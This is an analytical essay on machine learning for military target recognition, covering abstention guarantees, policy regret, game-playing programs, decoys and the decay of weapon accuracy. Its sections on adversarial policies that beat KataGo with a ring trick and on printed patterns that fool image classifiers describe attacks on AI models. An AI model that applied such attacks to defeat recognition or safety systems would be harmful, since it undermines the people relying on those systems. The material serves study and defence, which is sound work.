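A detector that has no basis for classifying a vehicle can abstain and pass the picture to a person. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee for this approach that holds even when an adversary chooses the new pictures with full knowledge of the detector. Their algorithm receives labelled training pictures and a batch of unlabelled new pictures, and it may abstain on any of the new ones.

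The detector must be able to abstain and to process images as a batch. If it couldn't abstain, it would have to guess about unfamiliar vehicles, as in the 23% example. Without the batch, an adversary who finds one picture it gets wrong can submit a thousand copies, each of which looks ordinary on its own.

Their method, Rejectron, starts by training a detector h in the usual way. It then searches the family for another detector that agrees with h on every training picture but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. The training data can't show which of the two is right, so the learner abstains wherever they disagree. Rejectron repeats the search until it finds no more such detectors.

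This works because the true rule is one of the possible rivals. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the family contains a rule that is always right, so h makes no mistakes in training and the true rule agrees with h there. If h were still wrong about many of the remaining new pictures, the true rule would disagree with h on every picture h got wrong, and the search would have found it.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then gets at most a share ε of the new pictures wrong, where

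ε = √((2v/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here n is the number of training pictures, and the batch contains the same number of new ones. The VC dimension, v, measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of pictures that it can label in every possible way. For a very simple family with v = 10 and δ = 1%, 10,000 training pictures and 10,000 new ones give an ε of about 17%, and a million of each give about 2%. The neural networks that armies use are vastly more flexible, so the formula gives no useful number for them.

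In a small experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on lower-case letters and then filled the test set with repeated copies of letters the classifier got wrong, or mixed in capitals. A simple version of the method kept its accuracy high and rejected mostly the repeated letters or the capitals.

The learner wrongly abstains on at most a share ε of the pictures that the adversary leaves unaltered, so the adversary can't stop it from working on those. But the learner may also abstain on every altered picture, so the total share of abstentions can be as high as ε plus the share altered. If an enemy changes the look of 40% of its vehicles, the detector may abstain on all the changed ones, and if the enemy changes every vehicle, the detector may abstain on all of them.

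Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on this. If an error costs 1, an abstention costs α and the adversary alters a share q of the pictures, then with probability at least 1 − δ

average cost ≤ αq + (2v · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ)) / n

Suppose an abstention counts as a fifth of an error, because an analyst can settle most cases in a minute. If the enemy alters 40% of the pictures, abstaining adds at most 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the average loss per picture. The learning term adds about 0.03 for the same simple family and 10,000 pictures. Guessing about the altered pictures would add 0.20 in the worse of the two worlds. But if an abstention counts as half an error, abstaining on the altered pictures also adds 0.20, so it is no better than guessing.

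In war, the enemy can also influence how much harm abstaining does. If the detector processes 10,000 pictures a day and passes on 4,000 to analysts who can check only 1,000, then 3,000 go unchecked, and each abstention does much more harm than the plan assumed. For an automatic gun that has to stop a vehicle within seconds, abstaining may be as bad as missing it. Still, abstention can turn a successful disguise into something closer to data denial, where the army at least knows that it lacks information. This is an improvement because a staff that knows it has 4,000 unidentified vehicles will plan differently from one that believes it has counted 4,000 trucks.

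The guarantee also has limits. It holds only if the correct label for each picture stays the same, so it doesn't cover flour trucks that start carrying rockets. The smallest combined rate of errors and abstentions that anyone can promise grows with the square root of the error rate of the best rule in the family. If that rule is wrong 1% of the time, the combined rate is nearer to 10% than to 1%. The learner also needs a whole batch of new pictures before it answers, so it suits an overnight review of drone footage much better than a missile in flight.

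Computation is another obstacle. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that earlier methods either relied on steps that are hard to compute even for simple families of rules or rejected a whole batch after a tiny change. They gave the first efficient methods that avoid both problems, but these are for rules such as decision trees and for training data with a simple, known distribution, which battlefield images don't have.

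### When the opponent reacts to the learner

So far the detector has learned once and then faced a hostile batch of data. Advocates of fast adaptation would let it keep learning, and the mathematics of online learning seems to support them. An online learner makes a choice in each round, sees how much it lost, and adjusts. Its usual measure of success is regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best single choice in hindsight:

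regret = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − min over y of Σ ℓₜ(y)

Here xₜ is the choice in round t, ℓₜ gives the loss for each choice in that round, and y is a single choice repeated in every round. Suppose a supply unit picks one of two roads each night. With a good algorithm, the regret grows more slowly than the number of nights, so the average regret per night falls towards zero. This holds for any sequence of losses, even one that an enemy has planned in advance.

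The guarantee means little when the enemy reacts to the unit's choices. Suppose that whenever the unit takes the north road, the enemy mines both roads for the following night. The unit takes the north road for 100 nights and hits mines on 99 of them. Its regret is zero, because the south road was also mined on those nights. But if it had used the south road from the start, it would have hit no mines.

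Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, traced the problem to what the learner compares itself with. Ordinary regret imagines that the learner secretly makes a different choice while the enemy goes on reacting to the original ones. They proposed policy regret, which lets the enemy react to the alternative too:

policy regret = Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ ℓₜ(y, …, y)

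Each loss now depends on the whole history of choices. In the example, the policy regret is 99. Arora and colleagues write that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

They also proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every reacting opponent. With two roads, any learner's first choice falls on one of them with a probability of at least a half. Suppose the enemy responds to that choice by mining both roads for the rest of the war, but the other road would have stayed safe if the unit had taken it from the start. The unit then loses about half of all nights on average, because the learner gets its first evidence only after making the mistake. An army faces a similar problem if it switches on a secret radar mode too early and the enemy learns to avoid it for good.

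An opponent with a copy of the learner's software has a further advantage. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent who runs a copy of EXP3, a standard online algorithm, and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3's losses then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, although sticking to any one option would have kept them much lower. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts.

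A better guarantee is possible when the enemy's response depends only on the last m rounds. The learner can hold each choice for a block of more than m rounds, average the losses over the block, and only then adjust. Policy regret then grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds, while ordinary regret can grow like √T. Ignoring constants, these are about 100 and 32 over 1,000 rounds, so regret is roughly three times as large when it accounts for the enemy's reactions.

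This counts against the view that an army should change its tactics as fast as it can. If it replaces a tactic before the enemy has responded, it learns only how the tactic works against an unprepared enemy, which usually makes the tactic look better than it is. It would do better to keep some tactics in use long enough to see the response, while changing others quickly. It is less clear whether real enemies forget. Crews may grow careless a month after the drones leave, but an army that has captured a guidance system will probably remember what it learned for years.

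### Poker, Stratego and fixed rules

Game theory offers a more hopeful answer, because a player can limit losses without predicting the opponent. Suppose that an ambush on the north road would destroy ten trucks, an ambush on the south road would destroy five, and the enemy can ambush only one road a night. If the convoy takes the north road at random one night in three, its average loss is 10 × ⅓ ≈ 3.3 trucks when the enemy waits in the north and 5 × ⅔ ≈ 3.3 when it waits in the south. Even an enemy who knows these probabilities can't raise the average loss. Choosing roads this way is an equilibrium strategy for a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

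Programs that approximate such strategies beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em poker in the late 2010s. Poker was manageable because a player can hold only 1,326 two-card hands, so a program can reason about all of them. In Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, more than 10³³ arrangements are possible. An industrial research effort on Stratego spent millions of dollars on computing without surpassing the best human players.

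*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that did surpass them. The program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train and learned by playing against itself. This kind of learning can go in circles, as when a rock-paper-scissors player learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. The researchers damped these cycles by making large changes early in training and smaller ones later. They also trained a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of those pieces, simulates its options against them, and adjusts its choice.

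Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him. He had three weeks to find a weakness, and the researchers paid him extra for each win. At the 2025 world championship, the program won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Programs have had similar success in other games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes the first superhuman player of Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors beat the two strongest human players of that real-time strategy game 189–67 and 32–18.

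These results are the best evidence that hidden information and a clever opponent need not defeat a machine. But the programs' records are stronger than their guarantees. An exact equilibrium limits losses to any opponent, but in large games the programs only approximate one, and nobody can calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against them. Zhang and Sandholm say that their search discards some positions that could matter in theory, although it usually works well in practice.

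The guarantee also depends on the rules staying fixed. If the enemy gets a drone that can watch both roads and call in an ambush on either, a convoy that still chooses roads with the same probabilities loses 6.7 trucks on average, twice as many as before. Ataraxos trained on a simulator that ran millions of moves per second and followed the rules exactly. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. A simulator of war can't include what the enemy hasn't invented yet. Even an exact equilibrium guarantees only the best result the game allows, which may still be a defeat for the weaker side.

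### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

Go seems an even safer case than Stratego, because its rules are fixed, nothing is hidden, and the best programs play far better than any human. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Idealised forms of self-play provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so one might have expected a program that had played itself for long enough to have few weaknesses left.

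Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it run KataGo's network on any position. When KataGo played without searching ahead, the attacker first learned to trick it into passing too early and won 99.9% of games. Training the attacker used 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then blocked the trick with a simple rule and ran the attack again.

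This time the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it unaided.

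KataGo's developers then added ring positions to its training, after which it never lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computing spent on the defence, and raised its win rate from 0 back to 92%. They also tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which also lost to ring attacks.

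| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows come from different attackers, so the differences between them are only a rough guide. The defences still helped somewhat, especially when the program had time to search further ahead. The trained defenders lost only a few per cent of games to attacks they had already met, but they did badly against new versions of the same trick, even those that look almost identical to a human. A novice can learn to avoid the ring after a short explanation, so a person supervising the program might have prevented many of these defeats.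 This supports keeping people involved where they have time to look.

The Go results also cast doubt on how much a winning record can prove. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and KataGo was stronger still. Ataraxos's 20 games against the best human are therefore little evidence that a trained attacker couldn't find a similar weakness in it. Its random play and its search may protect it better, but finding out requires training an attacker against it.

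For an army, the most worrying part may be how little computing the attack takes. An attacker that beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games used less than 5% of the defender's training computing. After 500 days on one graphics processor, or five days on a hundred, it was already winning more than 60% of games against a defender that searched less deeply. An enemy that captured a drone and could run its software would have the same kind of access these attackers had. Replacing the model would force the enemy to start again, but it might need only a week to find a new attack.

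This fits the claim that deception takes fewer resources than detection, even in a setting that should favour the defender. But a Go attacker can try a move with almost no effort and immediately see how the program responds, while an army has to build each disguise and can rarely test it on the enemy's sensors.

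## Do decoys and disguises fool real systems?

Good evidence about deception in war is scarce, because an army that builds a wooden tank has to wait for the enemy to bomb it to find out whether it works, and the pilot may never learn that it was wood. Much of the evidence comes from governments and companies with a stake in the results. Most of it also concerns human observers, because until recently people did nearly all the observing.

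A decoy can help its owner without fooling anyone. A defender who suspects that a drone is foam may still shoot at it to be safe, which uses up a missile. News reports often present evidence that a decoy used up the observer's missiles or time as evidence that it fooled the observer, or the reverse.

### The missing tanks of Kosovo

In the spring of 1999, NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces from attacking Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Yugoslav troops dispersed, hid their tanks under trees and in villages, and put out decoys. A pilot who flew there, writing for the US National Defense University's NDU Press (2019), recalled seeing more decoys as the war went on. The pilot also saw troops driving around in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules protected from attack.

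Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets out four rival counts of the army vehicles and guns that NATO hit:

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serb army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

As the war ended, Defense Secretary William Cohen presented the Pentagon's figures and said NATO had destroyed more than half of the artillery in Kosovo. The Serb figures came from a general who also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, but enemy fire had brought down only two.

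For its September count, NATO had about 200 people check 1,955 reports from pilots. They accepted a strike only if another source supported the pilot's report, such as cockpit video, later photographs or a visit to the site. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) explains that Newsweek used a leaked draft by a team that had searched Kosovo for wrecks in July. That team found 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. So the team found no wreck for at least 67 of the 93 "tanks" in NATO's count.

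*True Blue*, whose author had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, argues that the Yugoslavs used about a hundred heavy transporters to take damaged vehicles home. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study, gives reasons to doubt this. The Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters, the team that looked for wrecks found no drag marks, and crews had little reason to risk their lives for vehicles beyond repair. RAND's researchers thought it more likely that some weapons had missed and others had done damage that crews could repair on the spot. A critic's letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine supports them, reporting that NATO used 956 weapons against tanks and its pilots claimed 181 hits, but only 40 of the weapons were guided.

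Yugoslavia also had to declare its weapons every year under an arms control agreement. It reported 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later. The drop of nine suggests light losses, but investigators found more wrecked tanks than that, so the declarations can't be a full record of what NATO destroyed.

At least by NATO's official count, decoys account for little of the dispute, since they were hit in only 25 of its 1,102 confirmed strikes, or about 2%. Newsweek, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*, wrote that the bombs "blew up hundreds of cars, trucks and decoys", but the quotation doesn't give a separate number for decoys.

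The official figure is probably too low. If a pilot bombed a convincing wooden tank, the cockpit video would show a bomb hitting a tank, and the analysts would count that as their second source. NATO also rejected nearly half of the pilots' reports for lack of supporting evidence, and nobody knows how many of those strikes hit decoys. However, the ground team visited almost every site that pilots had named, and a bombed decoy usually leaves some debris.

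Pilots also made mistakes when no decoys were involved. The ground team found destroyed civilian vehicles at many places where pilots had reported hitting armour, and concluded that the pilots had probably mistaken some of them for armour. After B-52s bombed the area around Mount Pastrik, a pilot said quite a few vehicles had been destroyed, but a later search found no destroyed equipment.

Concealment seems to have protected far more vehicles than fakery did. Clouds covered at least half the sky for 72% of the campaign, pilots mostly stayed at medium altitude to avoid ground fire, and Yugoslav forces could stay under cover because NATO had no army there for them to fight. General Wesley Clark, who commanded the campaign, argued that the bombing had at least kept those forces hidden and ineffective. RAND's researchers were less convinced, because the number of Yugoslav ground troops in Kosovo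 more than tripled during the bombing and the troops kept attacking civilians.

### Tyres on parked bombers

In Kosovo, decoys and disguises were tested against pilots' eyes. The best-known disguise against software appeared in 2023 at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine, where crews laid car tyres over the wings and bodies of parked bombers. Satellite pictures showed at least five Tu-95s and three Tu-160s covered this way, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*.

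The tyres appeared just after Ukraine had adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. Satellite navigation takes the missile to the right area, where it compares images from an infrared camera with a stored picture of the target. Missiles of this type generally abort the attack if they find no match. If the missile required 80% of the picture to match and tyres changed the look of 30% of the aircraft (both figures are invented), the match couldn't exceed 70%, and the missile would reject a bomber that any person would recognise. Engineers could lower the requirement to 65%, but the missile would then accept more things that aren't bombers. It might also accept the outlines of bombers that Russia has painted on the tarmac at Engels-2.

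In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), gave the tyres Russia puts on its aircraft as an example of a wider problem. With tyres on the wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took this as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse missile seekers that identify targets by matching images.

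Moore's statement is useful because Moore probably knew the test results, but it does not name the models, describe a test or give a failure rate. "Difficulty" could mean that a model misses nine in ten tyre-covered bombers, or that it misses one in ten and used to miss none. The models had also presumably not been trained on pictures of planes covered in tyres. Moore proposed letting front-line users label new pictures and retrain the model themselves, because an enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day.

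The War Zone said in 2023 that it was unknown whether the tyres worked, and Moore's remarks did not settle the question. Crews also have to remove the tyres before every flight and put them back afterwards. Because tyres burn well, a small drone that would otherwise only have damaged a bomber might destroy it.

### What Operation Spiderweb tested

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia on trucks. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters they estimated that up to 20 were hit, about 10 of which were destroyed. Ukrainian footage showed drones diving onto bombers that had tyres on their wings.

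People steered the drones, watching video sent over Russian mobile phone networks, and a person can recognise a plane covered in tyres. The security service said that some drones switched to AI when they lost their signal, but the task it described for the AI was following a planned route. The raid therefore shows that tyres don't protect a bomber from a human pilot, but it doesn't show whether they can fool image-recognition software.

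The attack does not show whether an image-matching missile would have found the same bombers. Engels-2, where the tyres first appeared, was not among the bases hit. Finding out would require comparing attacks by the same automatic seeker on covered and uncovered aircraft. Ukraine could run such a test on its own old Soviet aircraft, and may well have done so, but it would have good reason to keep the result secret.

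The raid shows that a disguise may work against only one way of recognising a target. Russia had prepared for one way of recognising a bomber, and Ukraine used another. An attacker that relies on a single kind of seeker runs the same risk.

### Patterns made to fool a detector

Experiments can provide the failure rates that reports from airfields lack. Researchers calculate a pattern that should make a particular model give a wrong answer, print it, attach it to a real object and photograph the object. The first attempts often failed outside the laboratory. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, photographed altered stop signs from various distances and angles, and the model still got most of the pictures right.

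In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed patterns to fool a classifier across many views. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the classifier report a different sign, chosen by the researchers, in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) put printed patterns on or near real cars and photographed the cars from above. The patterns significantly reduced an object detector's ability to find the cars, even though changes in light, weather and distance tend to weaken the patterns' effect.

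These results show that a flat pattern can defeat a model on a real object outdoors, which was in doubt in 2017. But the conditions favoured the attackers. They could study the model they were trying to fool, which an army can seldom do, and the model had not been trained on their patterns. Tyres are cruder, but using them requires no knowledge of the model. The models in these experiments are several years old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a current system would perform.

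A drone also gets more than one look. If a pattern fooled a detector in each frame independently 84.8% of the time, it would fool it in ten frames in a row only 0.848¹⁰ ≈ 19% of the time. The real figure would be higher because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, but a drone that circles a vehicle gets some new information from each angle. However, a detector that raises an alarm whenever at least one frame in ten looks like a tank will also raise more false alarms about trucks.

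### Software said to see through decoys

The main evidence on the other side comes from Ukraine. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in 2025 by the American think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It concludes that target recognition software on drones "counters decoys and camouflage, which can deceive the human eye".

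This is plausible, since software can compare small details across thousands of examples of real tanks. But the study gives no count of decoys the software rejected or accepted. It also lists telling real threats from deceptions among the most pressing current problems, and reports that inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage confuse both the software and its operators.

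The two statements can both be true if the software recognises decoys it has trained on but struggles with new ones. Ukrainian engineers told CSIS that they keep retraining their models on recent battlefield data as the enemy changes its disguises, which supports this reading. KataGo similarly struggled with new attacks after it trained on ring attacks. Some of the people interviewed sell this software, so their accounts may be biased.

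Recognising targets from farther away may also make drones easier to fool with decoys. According to CSIS, the distance at which drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. This helps a drone lock on before it reaches the jammers that protect the target. But with the same camera and zoom, a tank at 1 km covers only about a ninth of the picture area that it would at about 330 metres, so the software has far less detail with which to tell a steel tank from a painted rubber decoy. A decoy is easiest to identify late in the approach, after the drone has already locked on.

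Soldiers can be faked too. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Russia was putting mannequins in trenches. According to the report's summary, AI systems "could mistake" a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it, though this is a possibility rather than a recorded case. It could happen because at least one Ukrainian targeting kit that CSIS describes, ZIR, recognises infantry as a class of target. Showing that mannequins fool software would require a count of the drones that hit them and a record of whether a person or a program chose each target.

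Adding a second kind of sensor is the obvious way to detect a mannequin, which gives off no body heat. CSIS describes an American drone used in Ukraine, the Skydio X10D, whose thermal camera helps operators judge whether a vehicle has run recently or is abandoned. The same camera should expose a mannequin unless someone has put a heater in it. CSIS also reports that Ukraine is moving towards combining drone video, satellite pictures, sound and text reports in one picture of the battlefield. That should make cheap decoys less useful, though CSIS doesn't measure how many more decoys this exposes.

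Behaviour may be harder to fake than appearance. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anybody, and asked how a decoy could imitate a real aircraft's signature and "pattern of life". Robots might help with this. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a main task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new plans. The plans show only that the Army expects deception to work.

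### Iran's dummy missile sites

According to a New York Times report that cited American intelligence assessments, many of the places that the United States and Israel hit in Iran in 2026 probably contained dummy installations, which may have drawn strikes away from working launchers. This account of the report comes from i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*.

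This evidence is better than most because the assessments came from the side that had reason to be embarrassed by them. They are still cautious, though, and don't give the number of decoys hit. They also describe other reasons why Iran still had so many missiles. It stored launchers deep underground and sometimes had them working again within hours of a strike. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions reports that Iran could still field up to 70% of its pre-war mobile launchers. Like the small number of wrecks in Kosovo, that figure reflects the combined effect of tunnels, repairs, dispersal and decoys, so we can't tell how much the decoys contributed.

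The assessments, as i24NEWS describes them, also don't attribute the errors to software. Palantir's Maven system helped the Americans find and rank targets, but a dummy site could just as easily have come from an analyst or an old file. To blame a model, investigators would need its original output for each site and a record of what people did with it.

Weaker claims have also circulated. On 4 March the Israeli military published a grainy infrared video of a strike on what it called an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* reports that some viewers thought the helicopter was painted on the ground, while others argued from the movement of the smoke that it was real. SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found no official confirmation that the helicopter was a decoy, and noted that people were also sharing older footage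 as proof of strikes on decoys.

Another popular picture seemed to show painted fighter jets that the Americans had bombed by mistake. Islam found in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* that somebody had made it with Google's AI tools. In July, Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) claimed that American strike footage showed attacks on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. The Iranian state owns Press TV and benefits from making the strikes look foolish. Even if the description is accurate, an abandoned boat is a decoy only if somebody left it there to attract a strike.

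A training set of "known decoys" built from such material would contain some wrong labels. A real helicopter labeled "painting" could do more harm than no example at all, since the model might learn to ignore real helicopters.

### Decoys that use up missiles

Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed decoys into its drone attacks on Ukraine. The two main types are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks, though a Ukrainian report he links to puts the share at about 40%. Both types are cheap and carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses incoming radar waves and reflects them back towards the radar. The lens gives a small foam drone a radar echo similar to an armed Shahed's.

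This is good evidence that a decoy can imitate a real weapon on one sensor, but not evidence about machine learning, because the lens changes the radar echo before any software interprets it. A different sensor might detect the difference. For example, the lens does not disguise an engine's sound. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones that cost about $500 per station and, according to CSIS, can distinguish drones with petrol engines from helicopters and cruise missiles by their sound. But CSIS does not report whether Zvook can tell a Gerbera from a Shahed, which is a harder task.

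How much decoys help an attacker depends on how many interceptors the defender has. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 armed drones and 100 decoys attack a city, and that each interceptor destroys its target. A defender with 120 interceptors who can't tell armed drones from decoys will destroy about 60 armed drones, and 40 will get through. Now suppose that software correctly identifies 80% of the decoys and wrongly labels 5% of the armed drones as decoys. The defender fires at the remaining 95 armed drones and 20 decoys, and only about five armed drones get through. With 200 interceptors, the defender could stop every armed drone without the software.

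The price of an interceptor matters as much as the number. It is worth firing when

p × D > C

An interceptor is worth firing when it costs less than the damage an armed drone would do multiplied by the chance that the drone is armed. If the damage would be $500,000, a $400,000 missile is worth firing only when that chance is above 80%. If half of the drones are decoys and the defender can't tell which, firing at each one costs more than the expected damage, but holding fire lets the armed drones through. A $2,500 interceptor is worth firing whenever the chance is above 0.5%, so the defender can shoot at everything and it hardly matters whether the decoys fool anyone.

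An attacker can also exhaust a defence without deceiving it. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, July 2026) reported that Iran was attacking with a mix of drones and advanced ballistic missiles while the United States ran short of interceptors. Those are real weapons, so even a perfect classifier would label them all as targets. Better recognition helps here only by identifying the weapons likely to do the most damage, so that the defender can save its last interceptors for them.

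Decoys can use up attention in a similar way, but there is less evidence for this. Maurin hypothesizes that even rejected decoys slow the enemy down. This is more likely to be true of analysts than of classifiers. Checking another thousand pictures takes a computer very little time, but if the software passes uncertain cases to people, a few hundred extra decoys could occupy them for most of a day.

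## How fast does performance decay, and can retraining keep up?

The best-measured case of an enemy making an accurate weapon less accurate is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that uses no machine learning. It uses GPS to steer to set coordinates and doesn't look for its target. Ukraine's first Excalibur shells in 2022 were very accurate, but by the summer of 2023 most shells were missing their targets. The case is useful because somebody counted the hits over several months, which is rare for any weapon in combat and rarer still for one that uses machine learning.

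Excalibur's rate of decline is only a rough guide to how fast an enemy can defeat a target detector. Russia had to notice the threat, work out what the shell depended on, and place jammers where they would be most effective. An army trying to beat a target detector goes through similar steps with nets and paint. But jamming a faint satellite signal is a different task from fooling an image classifier, so the two may take different amounts of time.

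### From 55% to 6%

Ukrainian researchers tracked nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. According to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times report, the share of confirmed hits peaked at 55% in January, then fell to 7% in July and 6% in August. The cost per hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. At a constant shell price, it would have risen about ninefold, not sixfold, so the two sets of figures probably don't cover exactly the same shells.

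The low figures are less certain than the high ones. The Washington Post, which obtained the Ukrainian assessments, reported that they relied on people seeing the shells land. Gunners fired far fewer shells later in the study, and observers did not see many of the impacts. If the researchers counted unobserved shells as misses, the low figures could greatly understate the true hit rate. For example, if 20% of the August shells hit their targets but observers saw only three in ten of those hits, the confirmed rate would be 6%. Still, gunners largely stopped using the shell, which supports the finding that its accuracy fell.

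The assessments blamed GPS jamming, but that may not be the cause. The Washington Post also reported that guided shells from other Western countries had become less effective, even though some of them don't use GPS, and nobody could say why. *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023) suggested that Russian jammers were more likely disrupting Excalibur's radar fuse, which tells the shell when to explode. If so, a better GPS receiver would not have solved the problem.

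### Six weeks or seven months?

Excalibur's hit rate fell much faster, in an example now well known in Washington. In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), Patt told a congressional subcommittee that Excalibur hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and only 6% "after 6 weeks". Patt, who co-wrote *The Quick and the Dead*, credited the example to Jack Watling of RUSI.

Watling's own paper with Sylvia, *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (2025), gives the same 70% for the shell's first deployment but dates the 6% to August 2023. Ukraine received the shells in March 2022, according to The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*, so the two figures are about 17 months apart.

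The collapse itself probably took about six weeks, after a long period in which the shell worked well. Taken literally, Patt's statement counts from first use, which doesn't fit a year of good results. The Kyiv Independent reports that Excaliburs suddenly started missing in March 2023, and *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* also dates the change to that month, adding that weeks went by without a successful hit. A fall from January's peak to those weeks in March would have taken roughly as long as Patt said, but this is a guess that only weekly hit rates could confirm.

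The decline may not have been steady either. In the summer of 2023, around when the Ukrainian count was at its lowest, a Western official said that Excalibur was hitting its targets again. Its accuracy may have recovered on one part of the front, or the official may have been wrong.

The starting figures differ because the 70% is for the first shells in 2022 and the 55% is for January 2023. Nearly a third of the shells failed even before the jamming, and Watling and Sylvia attribute most of those early misses to people who reported the wrong coordinates.

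### What frequent updates could save

A half-life gives a simple way to compare the two accounts. If performance falls by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time, the half-life h, the time it takes to halve, is

h = t × ln 2 / ln(p₀ / pₜ)

Here p₀ is the initial hit rate and pₜ is the hit rate after time t. A fall from 55% to 6% in seven months gives a half-life of about 2.2 months. A fall from 70% to 6% in six weeks gives a half-life of about 1.7 weeks, which means the hit rate decayed more than five times as fast.

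Now suppose that engineers update a weapon at regular intervals, and that each update restores it to its original performance. With T for the time between updates and k = ln 2 / h, the average share of fresh performance is

(1 − e^(−kT)) / (kT)

| Time between updates | Half-life of 1.7 weeks | Half-life of 2.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 82% | 96% |
| 4 weeks | 49% | 87% |
| 26 weeks | 9% | 45% |

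With an update every four weeks, a weapon that hits 70% of the time just after an update would average about 34% at the faster rate of decay and about 61% at the slower rate. An army therefore needs to know which rate it faces before deciding how much to spend on faster updates.

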